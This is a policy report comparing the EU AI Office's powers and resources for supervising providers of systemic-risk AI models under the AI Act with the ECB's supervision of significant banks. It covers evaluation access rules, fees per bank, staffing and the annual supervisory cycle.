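# Staff and budgets for supervising frontier AI in the EU, compared with bank supervision

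## What the two supervisors do, and what continuous supervision means

The AI Office, part of the European Commission's digital department, DG CONNECT, supervises the companies developing the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models on the EU market. It enforces the rules on general-purpose AI models in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. ECB Banking Supervision, an arm of the European Central Bank (ECB), directly supervises the largest banks in the euro area. EU countries outside the euro can ask to join its system.

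The ECB and the AI Office both supervise individual companies directly, a job the EU often leaves to national authorities. The ECB has done this since 2014, with standing teams that follow each large bank all year. That makes it a natural comparison for the AI Office, whose enforcement powers date only from 2 August 2026. It is unclear whether the AI Office can follow AI companies as continuously, or whether it can do little more than read the documents they send. That depends largely on staff and money, but also on the two supervisors' legal powers, which are quite different.

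### Whom each supervises, and against which risks

A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026), gives OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider. The AI Act has a separate category for the most capable models, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk" (systemic-risk models for short). A model enters this category if it reaches a defined level of capability or if the Commission decides to include it.

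Systemic risk here legally covers harm from a model's advanced capabilities to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if that harm can spread widely through the products built on the model. National authorities enforce much of the rest of the AI Act, but only the European Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models. According to the Commission's *Recital 162* page, which reproduces part of the Act's preamble, this is to make the best use of expertise gathered at EU level.

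The ECB's mandate comes from the SSM Regulation, a 2013 Council regulation named after the Single Supervisory Mechanism, which joins the ECB and the national supervisors. The ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision* dates the start of that system to 2014. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's official law database, a bank normally counts as significant if its assets exceed €30 billion, or if they exceed 20% of its country's GDP and are at least €5 billion. A bank also qualifies if it has sought or received direct aid from the euro area's rescue funds. As a rule, the three most significant banks in each participating country qualify too. National supervisors supervise the rest, though the ECB can take over any bank if consistent standards require it.

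The ECB supervises whole banks because a bank's failure could damage the financial system. It checks whether each bank has enough capital and liquidity (cash, or assets it can quickly turn into cash), whether it has lent too much to a single borrower, and whether its managers and internal controls are adequate. It also grants and withdraws banking licences and can remove unsuitable directors. The AI Office supervises only how a provider meets its duties for its models. A provider does not need a licence to release a model, but it must notify the Commission when it knows that it is developing a systemic-risk model.

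### What providers have to do

Article 55 of the AI Act gives providers of systemic-risk models four duties, on top of the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely. As the law appears on the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* page, the provider must:

- evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave);
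- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately against cyberattack.

Under all four duties the provider does the work and the AI Office checks it. Banking has a similar arrangement, since many banks use their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they need. In both fields, much depends on how far the supervisor can verify what the company reports.

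The voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 gives providers a way to show that they meet these duties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories and names Meta as the most prominent company that did not sign. A provider that does not follow the Code or a recognised European standard must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. According to Christoph, the Commission has told such providers to expect more requests for information.

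Signing a code of practice does not prove that a company complies with the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, amended the Act in July 2026. Its preamble states that codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption of conformity, so the AI Office still has to judge whether a signatory does what the Act requires.

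The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to models released on or after that date. Providers of older models generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### The AI Office's powers

*Article 89* of the Act, as published by the Future of Life Institute, gives the AI Office a general power to take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers comply with the Act and the codes they have signed. The Office does not need to suspect a breach first. Four other articles contain the specific tools.

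**Requests for information.** *Article 91* of the AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider for the documentation the Act requires it to draw up, and for any further information needed to assess compliance. A request must give its legal basis and purpose, specify what the Commission wants, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong or incomplete answers. Here too, the Commission does not need to suspect a breach. Christoph suggested that the AI Office could write to every signatory of the Code early on to establish a routine baseline, instead of waiting until something goes wrong, and Article 91 seems to allow this.

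**Evaluations.** Here the conditions are tighter. Under the European Commission's *Article 92* text, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, a body with one representative per member state, though it does not need the Board's consent. It may then evaluate a model on either of two grounds:

- to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, where the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient;
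- to investigate systemic risks at EU level, "in particular" after a qualified alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office.

The AI Office cannot use the compliance ground for routine testing, because it must first request information and find the answers insufficient. The systemic-risk ground requires neither a suspected breach nor an earlier request for information, and the words "in particular" make the panel's alert only an example of a trigger. (Christoph's summary mentions only the alert, which is narrower than the text.) On this reading, the AI Office could evaluate every new systemic-risk model on its own initiative, as long as it consults the Board and gives its reasons each time.

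Even this ground could be read more narrowly. The article refers to investigating risks, and every request for access must have its own purpose, reasons and deadline. The preamble, on the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 164* page, also mentions evaluations as a means of investigating possible infringements. This wording suggests a tool for individual cases. The most defensible reading is probably that the AI Office may test a systemic-risk model, and test it again later, whenever it can state a reason connected with systemic risk. The Act gives it no right to test on a fixed schedule, and a provider could contest a programme that looked like scheduled testing. The general monitoring power presumably lets the Office try out a model through its public interface, as any customer can, but that would not give it access to anything the public cannot see.

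Once an evaluation is under way, access can go very deep. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) contains the detailed rules, which have been in force since 10 August 2026 according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The AI Office can ask for:

- the source code;
- the model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour);
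- the infrastructure that hosts the model;
- any level of access that the provider gives its own employees.

The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Outside experts may carry out the work, and when the Commission judges their independence, it must look at their contracts with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. The same regulation covers information that providers share in real time through software interfaces, but it sets only how and for how long they share it, so the duty to share would still have to come from the Act.

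**Corrective measures.** The European Commission's *Article 93* text describes three ways the Commission can ask a provider to change its conduct. It can ask the provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the documentation duties and the duty of non-EU providers to appoint a representative. That clause omits Article 55, which contains the four duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission can also ask the provider to mitigate a systemic risk, but only where an evaluation under Article 92 has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". Finally, it can ask the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.

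Suppose a provider's risk assessment barely covers misuse of its model for cyberattacks. The AI Office can ask for more detail, and it can open a case for breach of Article 55. But it must evaluate the model before it can require specific safeguards under the mitigation clause. An AI Office without the staff or contractors to run evaluations would therefore lose much of its power to order safeguards.

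A provider may offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. In urgent cases, the implementing regulation also lets the Commission impose interim measures before formal proceedings begin, if there is a risk of serious damage and a first look at the evidence points to an infringement. These measures can go as far as keeping a model off the market.

*Article 101* lets the European Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph puts 3% at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. The same limit applies to a provider that withholds information or refuses access to its model. Christoph gives a lower limit of 1% or €7.5 million for those cases, but it does not appear in Article 101. A provider can be fined only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and it has the right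 to respond to the Commission's preliminary findings first.

### How the ECB's powers differ

The SSM Regulation gives the ECB broader powers with fewer conditions. Article 10 lets the ECB require all information necessary for its tasks, including data "at recurring intervals and in specified formats". The duty to supply it extends to firms to which a bank has outsourced work, and professional secrecy doesn't exempt anyone. Article 91 of the AI Act has no wording on recurring data. The AI Office could perhaps reach a similar result by repeating its requests, but each request would need its own stated purpose and deadline.

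Under Article 11 the ECB can examine a bank's books and records, take copies, and obtain explanations from the bank's staff. Article 12 also lets it conduct "all necessary on-site inspections" at the bank's premises, without warning if the inspection would otherwise be less effective. The ECB must adopt a decision and notify the national supervisor, but it does not have to suspect a breach or try a written request first.

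Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act contain no power to enter premises, but the AI Omnibus created one in the new Article 75a. Officials of the AI Office may now enter business premises in the EU, examine and copy data, question staff and seal rooms, even before a formal investigation begins. The power is for supervising certain AI systems, meaning products such as chatbots rather than the models inside them. With some exceptions, it covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. It does not extend to the duties for models in Article 55.

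A company can therefore face an inspection over its chatbot but not over the risk assessment of the model that runs it. An inspection of the chatbot might still turn up information relevant to the model. Article 75a restricts the use of such information to the purposes of the AI Act, which includes the rules on models, so the AI Office could perhaps use it, but this is untested. Inspectors must also state the subject and purpose of their visit, and they can enter only premises in the EU, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California.

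The gap looks deliberate, or at least hard to explain by inexperience with inspection powers. The Omnibus provisions on court approval for inspections closely follow those in the SSM Regulation, including the rule that a national judge may not question whether the inspection is necessary. The European Parliament and Council adopted a bank-style inspection power for AI systems but did not add one to the rules for AI models.

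The ECB can also intervene earlier. Article 16 of the SSM Regulation lets it act when a bank breaches its requirements, when there is evidence that the bank is likely to breach them within 12 months, or when a supervisory review finds that its risk management or capital is inadequate. The ECB can then demand more capital, restrict parts of the business or set a deadline for a plan to fix the problem. Its maximum fine is also higher, at 10% of annual turnover or twice the profit gained or loss avoided through the breach.

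### Five tests for continuous supervision

Continuous supervision means that a standing team gathers its own information all year, tests it and follows up, without waiting for a suspected breach. Document review means reading and questioning what a company chooses to submit or has to submit. The line between them is not sharp, and bank supervisors read a great many documents too. Five tests help to place a supervisor between the two:

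1. **A standing team for each company.** The same people follow one company for long enough to know its business and notice when something changes. A general pool of staff who turn to a company when its report arrives would fail this test.
2. **Information the supervisor gathers itself.** The supervisor decides which data it needs and how often, and it has sources besides the company's own written account.
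3. **The ability to test that information.** Staff or appointed experts can check a claim by their own work, for example by running an evaluation on a model or comparing a bank's calculation with the underlying loan files.
4. **A regular cycle.** Reviews come round on a timetable, including for companies that nobody suspects of anything.
5. **Follow-up until faults are fixed.** The supervisor sets a deadline, checks that the repair works and takes stronger action if it does not. Sending a critical letter is only the start.

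A supervisor can fail any of these tests because it lacks staff or legal power. More money can pay for engineers, but the AI Office needs new legislation to get the right to inspect a laboratory's compliance with Article 55.

Only a lack of resources keeps the AI Office from assigning a permanent team to each provider, since nothing in the AI Act prevents it. Resources are also the obstacle to most of the testing, because Article 92 already allows access as deep as an employee's, but the Office needs staff who can use it. The Act provides less support than the ECB's rules do for gathering its own information and reviewing on a regular cycle, but it leaves room for both. The SSM Regulation makes supervisory reviews one of the ECB's tasks. The AI Act sets no comparable cycle for models, though the AI Office could adopt one under its monitoring power. The legal limits are tightest on follow-up,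 because a request to mitigate a systemic risk depends on an earlier evaluation.

The Omnibus also added a paragraph to Article 64 that entitles the AI Office to "adequate resources" for enforcement, but "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". The paragraph sets no number of posts or euros, and in practice the amount still depends on the EU's yearly budget.

It can be hard to tell from outside which shortage is limiting supervision, or whether there is one. If the AI Office never evaluates a particular model, it may lack the staff, doubt that the conditions of Article 92 are met, or prefer informal talks with the provider. *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a European Commission FAQ page, describes technical compliance dialogues, the Commission's informal exchanges with providers, as "a first tool of choice". The Commission may turn to its formal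 powers where those dialogues are not sufficient.

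## The European Central Bank: staff and fees per bank

ECB Banking Supervision cost €689.8 million in 2025, which banks paid through a yearly fee. That works out at about €5.8 million for each significant bank, although the largest banks pay far more and the smallest far less. The full cost of supervising a large bank is higher still, because national supervisors pay the staff they lend to the ECB.

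### What the money pays for

In its annual report on supervision in 2025, the ECB (2026) divides its spending by function, in millions of euros:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct supervision of significant banks | 340.8 | 346.3 | 351.6 |
| Oversight of smaller banks' supervision | 15.3 | 16.2 | 15.4 |
| General tasks and specialised services | 324.6 | 327.3 | 339.7 |
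| Total (lines may not add up because of rounding) | 680.6 | 689.8 | 706.7 |

According to the ECB's *Total annual fees*, direct supervision consists mainly of on-site inspections and the work of the Joint Supervisory Teams, the standing teams assigned to each significant bank. The general tasks serve many banks at once and include statistics, legal services and work on risks to the financial system as a whole.

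All these lines include overheads. The supervisors share offices, translators, general IT and other services with the ECB's central banking side, and their share of these services cost €264.6 million in 2025, or 38% of the total. Part of the €346.3 million for direct supervision therefore pays for shared services.

The ECB also breaks the same total down by activity. Supervising banks from the ECB's own offices ("off-site supervision") cost €258.0 million and on-site inspections cost €104.5 million, together just over half of the total. Policy, advisory and regulatory work cost another €191.7 million.

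Reported spending on inspections rose by 24% from €84.1 million in 2024, mostly because the ECB moved €16.7 million of costs into this category from off-site supervision. Without the move, the increase would have been about 4%.

The ECB spent €37.1 million on consultants for its core supervisory tasks in 2025, about 5% of the total. It uses them for specialised knowledge and when the workload peaks. This was €5.0 million less than in 2024, partly because inspections needed fewer consultants. The fall follows a policy of replacing consultants with staff. In written replies to the EU's external auditor, the European Court of Auditors, the ECB (2023) listed 43 new permanent full-time equivalents for 2023 and six more for 2024. It also planned 16 for 2025, using staff from national central banks and international organisations. All of them were for inspections and internal model investigations,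 which are in-depth checks of banks' own capital models. The ECB expected the switch to leave supervisory fees unchanged.

The ECB's spending on supervision was 19% higher in 2025 than in 2021, before adjusting for inflation, for about the same number of significant banks. It spent €577.5 million in 2021, according to the European Court of Auditors' *ECB supervision of banks' credit risk needs improvement* (2023).

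The ECB spent 98% of what it had planned to spend in 2025. Its spending ceiling for 2026, €706.7 million, is only 0.4% above the 2025 ceiling, and it expects to use nearly all of it. The ECB says this leaves less room to respond to unexpected events during the year.

### The average per significant bank

The calculations here use 113 significant banks, though the number varies slightly with the date and the definition. The ECB directly supervised 113 banking groups in January 2024. Its *Supervisory Banking Statistics, Third quarter 2025* (2025) show 113 significant banks in the first two quarters of 2025 and 111 in the third. The ECB's *How is the annual supervisory fee calculated?* gives an average of 113 fee payers in 2025 and 114 in 2021, but the ECB warns that the number of payers differs from the number of supervised banks.

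The ECB attributes €659.0 million of its 2025 spending to significant banks. This consists of €346.3 million for supervising them directly and about €312.7 million of the €327.3 million spent on general tasks. The ECB divides the general costs in proportion to what it spends on direct supervision and on overseeing the supervision of smaller banks, which cost €16.2 million. Significant banks account for 95.5% of those two amounts combined, so they bear the same share of the general costs.

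The averages are then:

- **all costs for significant banks:** €659.0 million ÷ 113 = €5.83 million per bank;
- **direct supervision alone:** €346.3 million ÷ 113 = €3.06 million per bank.

With 111 banks, the results would be €5.94 million and €3.12 million, so the exact count makes little difference. For 2026, the ECB expects to spend €677.0 million on significant banks, which would be about €6.0 million per bank.

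The lower average is closer to what the ECB spends on following and inspecting an individual bank. The higher one includes the lawyers, statisticians and policy staff who support the teams, and a supervisor starting from scratch would need to pay for some of them too.

Neither average describes a typical bank very well. The 111 banks classed as significant in the third quarter of 2025 had average assets of about €250 billion, from a total of €27.8 trillion. That is more than eight times the €30 billion at which a bank normally becomes significant. Yet nine of the fee payers in 2025 had assets of €10 billion or less, because banks can also qualify as significant for reasons other than size.

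### How the ECB shares out the bill

The SSM Regulation requires the ECB to devote adequate resources to supervision. The AI Omnibus has similar wording for the AI Office, but the ECB can charge its costs to the banks it supervises. Every supervised bank in the participating countries pays a fee, including the small banks that national supervisors oversee. A banking group nominates one of its members to pay for the whole group.

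The ECB charges banks after each year ends, based on what it actually spent. It levied the fee for 2025 in the second quarter of 2026. The total was €690.0 million, slightly more than the year's spending because of corrections to earlier fees. Significant banks paid €659.1 million of this. The remaining €30.9 million came from 1,904 payers among the smaller banks, an average of about €16,000 each.

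For a significant bank, the fee has a minimum part and a variable part.

The ECB sets the minimum part of each bank's fee by dividing 10% of the total fees for significant banks equally among them. For 2025 this was €65.9 million divided among 113 banks, or about €583,000 each. Banks with assets of €10 billion or less pay half, about €292,000.

The ECB divides the rest of the total, the variable part, among banks according to their total assets and total risk exposure, which counts risky loans and investments more heavily than safe ones. For 2025, this part was about €595.8 million after the minimum payments, including the discount for the nine small payers. Across all significant banks, the 2025 fee was based on assets of €24,939 billion and a risk exposure of €7,900 billion. This asset total is lower than the one in the banking statistics, at least partly because banks can leave out subsidiaries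 in countries that do not participate in the system.

A hypothetical bank with 1% of both measures would have assets of about €249 billion and a risk exposure of €79 billion. The variable part of its fee would be 1% of €595.8 million, or €5.96 million. With the minimum part of €0.58 million, it would pay €6.54 million in total.

The same calculation gives quite different results for a very small bank and a very large one. Both banks are also hypothetical, and each one's share of total assets equals its share of total risk exposure.

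| Assets | Risk exposure | Minimum part | Variable part | Fee for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €10 billion | €3.2 billion | €0.29 million | €0.24 million | €0.53 million |
| €249 billion | €79 billion | €0.58 million | €5.96 million | €6.54 million |
| €1,995 billion | €632 billion | €0.58 million | €47.67 million | €48.25 million |

The largest of the three pays about 91 times as much as the smallest, and more than eight times the average of €5.8 million. The fee also depends on risk. If the middle bank had 1.5% of the total risk exposure but still 1% of the assets, its fee would rise from €6.5 million to about €8.0 million, assuming the two measures count equally.

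The fee is only a rough guide to how much supervision a bank receives, because the ECB sets it by a formula rather than by the hours a team works. A small bank in serious trouble could take up more of its supervisors' time than its fee would cover. Still, the formula is meant to reflect a bank's importance and risk, so the largest banks probably receive much more attention than the average suggests.

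The ECB calculates that its fees equal 0.19% of significant banks' administrative expenses and depreciation, and 0.04% for smaller banks. The first figure implies that significant banks' expenses and depreciation totalled roughly €350 billion. The percentages exclude what a bank spends on answering its supervisors' questions and anything it pays to its national supervisor.

The ECB's income from penalties on banks was €28.5 million in 2025, but it does not count this money when it calculates supervisory fees. Fining more banks therefore does not increase the supervisors' budget or reduce the fees banks pay.

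### The staff on national payrolls

The ECB's budget covers its own expenses, but not the national supervisors' employees who are assigned to the Joint Supervisory Teams and to on-site inspections. EU rules require national supervisors to provide staff for the teams, but their salaries come from national budgets.

This hidden contribution is very large for inspections. The ECB wrote in March 2023 that it provided only about 7% of the system's staff for on-site work. National supervisors presumably provided nearly all the rest. The €104.5 million that the ECB spent on inspections in 2025 is therefore well below their full cost.

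Multiplying that amount by 14 would probably overstate the full cost, because the ECB's figure includes overheads and its share of the staff has probably risen since it began to replace consultants with its own inspectors. But the average of €5.8 million per significant bank is best read as a minimum, since the full cost to the public authorities could be much higher.

The ECB's budget allows a rough estimate of its own supervisory staff. Excluding shared services, the ECB spent €425.2 million on supervision in 2025, which covered travel, training, consultants and specialised software as well as salaries. If this came to between €250,000 and €300,000 for each full-time post, the ECB would have roughly 1,400 to 1,700 posts, or about 13 to 15 per significant bank. The cost per post is an assumption, so the estimate shows only the order of magnitude. It also counts all supervisory staff, including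 inspectors, lawyers and those who oversee the supervision of smaller banks, so the team for an average significant bank would have fewer than 13 to 15 ECB members.

The wider system is several times larger. SSMnet, the internal information platform that the ECB shares with the national supervisors, had 6,500 active users in early 2023. This figure is a rough indication of how many supervisors the ECB can draw on for advice or temporary help. It doesn't measure the staff who work on significant banks, because many of the users presumably supervise smaller ones.

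The ECB generally advertises vacancies internally first, except for entry-level jobs. Its external recruitment campaigns brought in 40 people for longer-term positions in 2023 (ECB, 2024) and 22 in 2025. Staff also move between Joint Supervisory Teams, as 48 people did in 2023, under a yearly rotation meant partly to keep supervisors from growing too close to the bank they oversee.

Even the ECB has a weak point in technical skills. When it assessed its readiness in 2023, it found that it needed to develop its expertise in IT and cyber risk, climate risk and digital transformation. It set aside 35 positions for 2024 to support work in these areas. Two years later, its training plans again focused on IT security, outsourcing and cyber risk, partly because it had a new mandate under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, an EU law on how financial firms protect themselves against IT failures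 and cyberattacks.

### How the ECB built up its supervision

The ECB had about a year to prepare, from the adoption of the SSM Regulation in October 2013 to the start of supervision in November 2014. A large part of the preparation was a detailed check of the asset quality of 130 banks, with combined assets of €22 trillion, and a test of whether they could withstand a recession.

The October 2014 results showed that 25 of these banks had too little capital at the end of 2013. Twelve had already raised enough to close the gap by the time the results came out. The exercise meant that the ECB had checked the banks' accounts itself before it began supervising them. It was too demanding to repeat every year for every bank, and the ECB has since carried out such assessments for only a few banks at a time.

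Starting supervision also required new IT systems, which the ECB paid for over many years. In 2024 it still charged €19.0 million for its original supervisory information system and its stress-test platform. The last such charge, in 2025, was €3.8 million.

The supervisory teams proved harder to set up than the institution itself. In Special Report 29/2016, subtitled "Good start but further improvements needed", the European Court of Auditors criticised the new system for having too few supervisory staff and relying heavily on inspectors from national supervisors. Its recommendations also covered the mix of skills within teams and how the ECB could find out what its supervisors were good at.

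When the auditors followed up on these recommendations in 2023, the ECB said that the leaders of each Joint Supervisory Team now agree yearly targets for the profiles they need. It also said that supervisors can choose to list their expertise and languages on the shared platform, and that it had increased the capacity of its internal auditors.

The ECB, however, saw no need to change the rules on national staff. It argued that national supervisors already have a legal duty to provide staff and to cooperate in good faith, and that the gap between the staff they promised and the staff they delivered had shrunk since 2016. The gap was still 4% of the 2019 commitments. That is small for the system as a whole, but the shortfalls in individual countries may be larger.

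The ECB's own supervisory staff could keep growing for longer than its other staff. In 2016 the ECB's Governing Council, which also sets monetary policy, decided to stabilise headcount and total costs in central banking and shared services by 2019 at the latest. In 2019 it approved additional resources for supervision in 2020, 2021 and 2022, with the general limit to apply from 2023, about eight years after the supervisory arm opened.

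### Too few inspectors, again

The auditors reported again in May 2023, this time on how the ECB supervises credit risk, the risk that borrowers do not repay their loans. They found that the ECB was often too lenient, especially with the weakest banks, and did not always have enough supervisors (Reuters, *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk*, 2023). Nine of the 22 national supervisors provided too few people for the Joint Supervisory Teams (Cyprus Mail, *Audit finds holes in ECB's management of bank credit risk*, 2023).

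In its annual report for 2023, the ECB summarised the same audit more favourably, emphasising the auditors' conclusion that its credit risk assessments had some shortcomings but were generally of good quality. A separate European Commission review, published a month before the audit, found that the system worked well overall. These judgements are compatible, since a supervisor can assess a bank correctly and still respond too gently, a problem that more staff would not necessarily fix.

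The shortage of inspectors was more clearly a resource problem. In its replies to the auditors, the ECB confirmed that in 2021 it could not find staff from within the system for 10% of the investigations it had prioritised in one category, probably on-site inspections, and 26% in another, probably internal model investigations. Some may have gone ahead with consultants, so the percentages do not necessarily show how many the ECB had to drop.

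The ECB agreed that it should monitor more closely whether national supervisors meet their staffing commitments, and promised to consider by mid-2024 whether it needed a more formal way to escalate such problems. But it said it has "no formal powers to compel" national supervisors to keep their commitments. It can raise a shortage with more senior officials or send a letter. National law may also limit a supervisor's staff regardless of how risky the country's banks are.

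The ECB rejected the auditors' recommendation on its own supervisory headcount. It argued that the limit encourages managers to set priorities and makes the best use of the banks' fees. The supervisors could still ask for more posts if they received a new mandate or their tasks grew substantially. The Council had granted such requests for 2022 and 2023, and the ECB's 2025 costs reflect additional posts for stress tests and for the new law on digital resilience.

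This defence is only partly convincing. Posts added to handle new laws do not relieve a staff shortage in existing work. The 43 posts for 2023 largely replaced consultants, so they probably improved the quality and continuity of inspections more than they increased the number the ECB could carry out.

The dispute also shows that fee income does not determine the number of supervisors. Banks pay for practically all of the ECB's supervision, but the fees are less than 0.2% of their administrative expenses, so they could presumably afford more. The Governing Council limited the number of posts under a policy of stable costs that it applied to the whole ECB. The Council adopts the budget, although the Chair and Vice-Chair of the Supervisory Board, which prepares supervisory decisions, have a say in it.

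## How a large bank is supervised over a year

A large bank's supervisory year starts with a work plan, which supervisors share with the bank by the end of December, and leads to a decision on its capital the following autumn. In between, the bank reports data, its managers meet the supervisors, and inspectors may spend weeks or months on its premises. This section follows a hypothetical bank based in Germany, with a subsidiary in Italy and a total risk exposure of €100 billion. Most public information about supervision comes from the ECB itself, so it is easier to establish what supervisors do than how well supervision works.

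### The standing team

The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, explains that the national members of a German bank's Joint Supervisory Team come from both its own staff and BaFin, the financial regulator. The Italian supervisor would also send staff, because the bank has a subsidiary in Italy.

A coordinator from the ECB leads the team. The ECB generally chooses someone from a different country than the bank and appoints them for three to five years. Each national supervisor involved provides a sub-coordinator responsible for a particular country or topic, and experts make up the rest of the team. The team's size depends on the bank's size, business model and risks.

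National supervisors choose which of their staff join these teams, but the ECB can require them to change an appointment. The ECB regulation on the teams, as published by Better Regulation, also allows one national employee to belong to several teams, so some members probably divide their time between banks.

The ECB clearly meets the test of having a standing team for each company. A coordinator who stays three to five years sees several full reviews of the same bank, though the bank's managers may well have been there longer. The team works mostly from its own offices, whereas US supervisors station resident examiners inside the largest banks.

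### The plan

Planning starts with priorities for the whole banking system, which the ECB sets for three years and updates annually. For 2026 to 2028 they include sound lending, the effects of geopolitical shocks, and banks' IT and operational resilience. The ECB and the national supervisors then decide which banks to include in thematic reviews and inspections. The team that supervises the bank adds work on problems specific to that bank.

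The result is the bank's Supervisory Examination Programme for the year. The bank receives a simplified version that lists the activities for which it must provide staff or information. Some are routine legal tasks, such as the yearly check that the bank still counts as significant. Others could be an analysis of its business model or of how its board works. Supervisory teams usually plan more activities for larger or riskier banks.

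A bank is therefore on the timetable even if nobody suspects a problem, as the test of a regular cycle requires. The plan can change during the year, and the ECB can add an inspection without warning if something serious happens.

### Data and meetings

The Joint Supervisory Team gets most of its information about the bank from the bank itself, so an ordinary week's work is much like document review. The ECB's *Guide to on-site inspections and internal model investigations* (2018) states that ongoing supervision relies mainly on reported information, and that one purpose of inspections is to check whether that information is accurate.

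The main difference is that supervisors decide what the bank reports and in what form. Banks fill in standard templates from the European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes detailed banking rules, so supervisors can compare figures across banks. The ECB adds its own data collection, the "short-term exercise", and sends extra requests to look into new risks. It keeps a database of these requests to limit the burden on banks.

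Supervisors also check the data for errors. Since June 2025 the ECB has asked banks to explain any significant revision to their reports. Once a year it compares selected figures that banks publish with those they report privately. Each bank's management must sign a statement accepting responsibility for the quality of its data. Errors persist, mostly because banks misread the requirements, have software problems or make manual mistakes.

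Stress tests show how a bank would cope with conditions it has not yet faced. In 2025, 96 banks took part in a test based on a severe but plausible recession. The banks use a common method, and the ECB checks the quality of what they submit. For 2026, the ECB planned to start instead from severe damage to each bank's finances and identify which geopolitical events could cause it.

The team discusses its findings with the bank's managers throughout the year. It can also spend several days at the bank on a "deep dive" into one subject, such as the bank's early warning system for loans that may go bad. These visits do not legally count as inspections.

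Other meetings bring several banks together, which helps supervisors see what is normal. In 2025, for example, the ECB held workshops with 13 banks on their use of AI for credit scoring and fraud detection. After comparing how banks lend to heavily indebted companies, the teams sent recommendations to 12 banks.

Some information reaches the ECB without passing through the bank's management. The ECB received 416 whistleblowing reports in 2025, of which 155 alleged breaches of EU law within its remit. It sends such reports to the team supervising the bank. In 24% of the main follow-up actions that year, supervisors asked for an internal audit or an on-site inspection. The ECB therefore meets the test of gathering its own information, although its everyday work depends heavily on the banks' figures.

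### The review and the decision

In the supervisory review (SREP), the team uses this material to assess the bank's business model, its governance, and the risks to its capital and liquidity. It then gives the bank an overall score, where lower is better. The average score improved from 2.6 in 2024 to 2.5 in 2025, with 19% of banks scoring better than the year before and 6% scoring worse. The 2025 review covered 105 banks, according to European Newsroom's *ECB finds big eurozone banks robust but warns of geopolitical risks* (2025).

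The review has three main outcomes for the bank:

- a binding capital requirement for its particular risks, on top of the legal minimum that applies to every bank;
- non-binding guidance on how much more capital it should hold, based on the stress test;
- instructions or recommendations to fix specific faults.

The median of the individual requirements was 2.3% of risk exposure, which would be €2.3 billion for the hypothetical bank. All requirements and guidance together averaged 15.6%, or €15.6 billion. The ECB (2025) described its capital requirements for 2026 as broadly stable. But if the team raised this bank's requirement by 0.1 percentage points because of weak risk management, the bank would need another €100 million of capital, even if it had broken no rule. The AI Office has no comparable way to impose a financial cost on a provider for a weakness.

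The team cannot impose such a decision alone. The ECB's Supervisory Board approves a draft, and the bank usually has two weeks to comment. The Board then considers the revised text, which is adopted unless the Governing Council objects. The 2025 round ended in October, six weeks earlier than in previous years.

The ECB took 2,549 supervisory decisions on individual institutions in 2025, but this total is a poor measure of how closely it supervises each bank. Only 4.0%, about 100, came from the supervisory review. Nearly half (48.8%) concerned the suitability of directors and senior managers, and others covered routine matters such as changes to a bank's capital. The total also includes some decisions on smaller banks or their buyers, and 128 operations that the ECB approved by not objecting in time.

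Even so, the ECB had concerns in about 41% of the suitability checks, most often about the person's available time, experience or conflicts of interest. Banks withdrew 30 applications after the ECB signalled serious doubts.

### On-site inspections

In an inspection, a separate team examines one area of the bank in depth. The ECB appoints a head of mission from its own staff or from a national supervisor. Members of the Joint Supervisory Team can take part but cannot lead the inspection, and only the head of mission signs the report. This gives the bank's usual supervisors a second opinion from people who have not spent years working with its managers.

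According to the ECB's guide, a planned inspection goes through these steps:

1. The ECB adopts a decision that sets out the subject and purpose, and notifies the bank at least five working days before the start.
2. The head of mission agrees the scope with the bank's usual team and sends the bank a first request for documents and data.
3. After a kick-off meeting with the responsible senior manager, the inspectors start work at the bank.
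4. They write a draft report, which ECB staff check for consistency with other inspections. The bank discusses it with the inspectors and has two weeks to comment in writing.
5. The head of mission signs the final report, and the Joint Supervisory Team takes over the follow-up.

At the bank, the inspectors have their own lockable room and read-only access to all relevant IT systems and databases. They can question employees at any level without the bank's official contact person present.

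Suppose the bank reports that a property company is repaying its loan normally. Inspectors can read the loan file, check how the bank valued the building that secures the loan, and recalculate the expected loss. They can also ask the borrower to confirm the figures, or follow a loan through the bank's systems to see whether staff apply the written procedure. If a sample of files contains many mistakes, inspectors can estimate the extent of the problem across the portfolio.

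This meets the test that supervisors check a company's claims through their own work. In 2025 inspectors found breaches of the rules and miscalculated risks. They also found that some banks were slow to notice when borrowers were in trouble, and that there were serious weaknesses in how banks estimated future losses on loans that were still being repaid.

Inspectors grade each finding from F1 (low impact) to F4 (very high impact). Most inspections end with a letter of non-binding recommendations, but the ECB can adopt a legally binding decision instead. The ECB says it plans to publish a revised guide by the end of 2026, so some details of the procedure may change.

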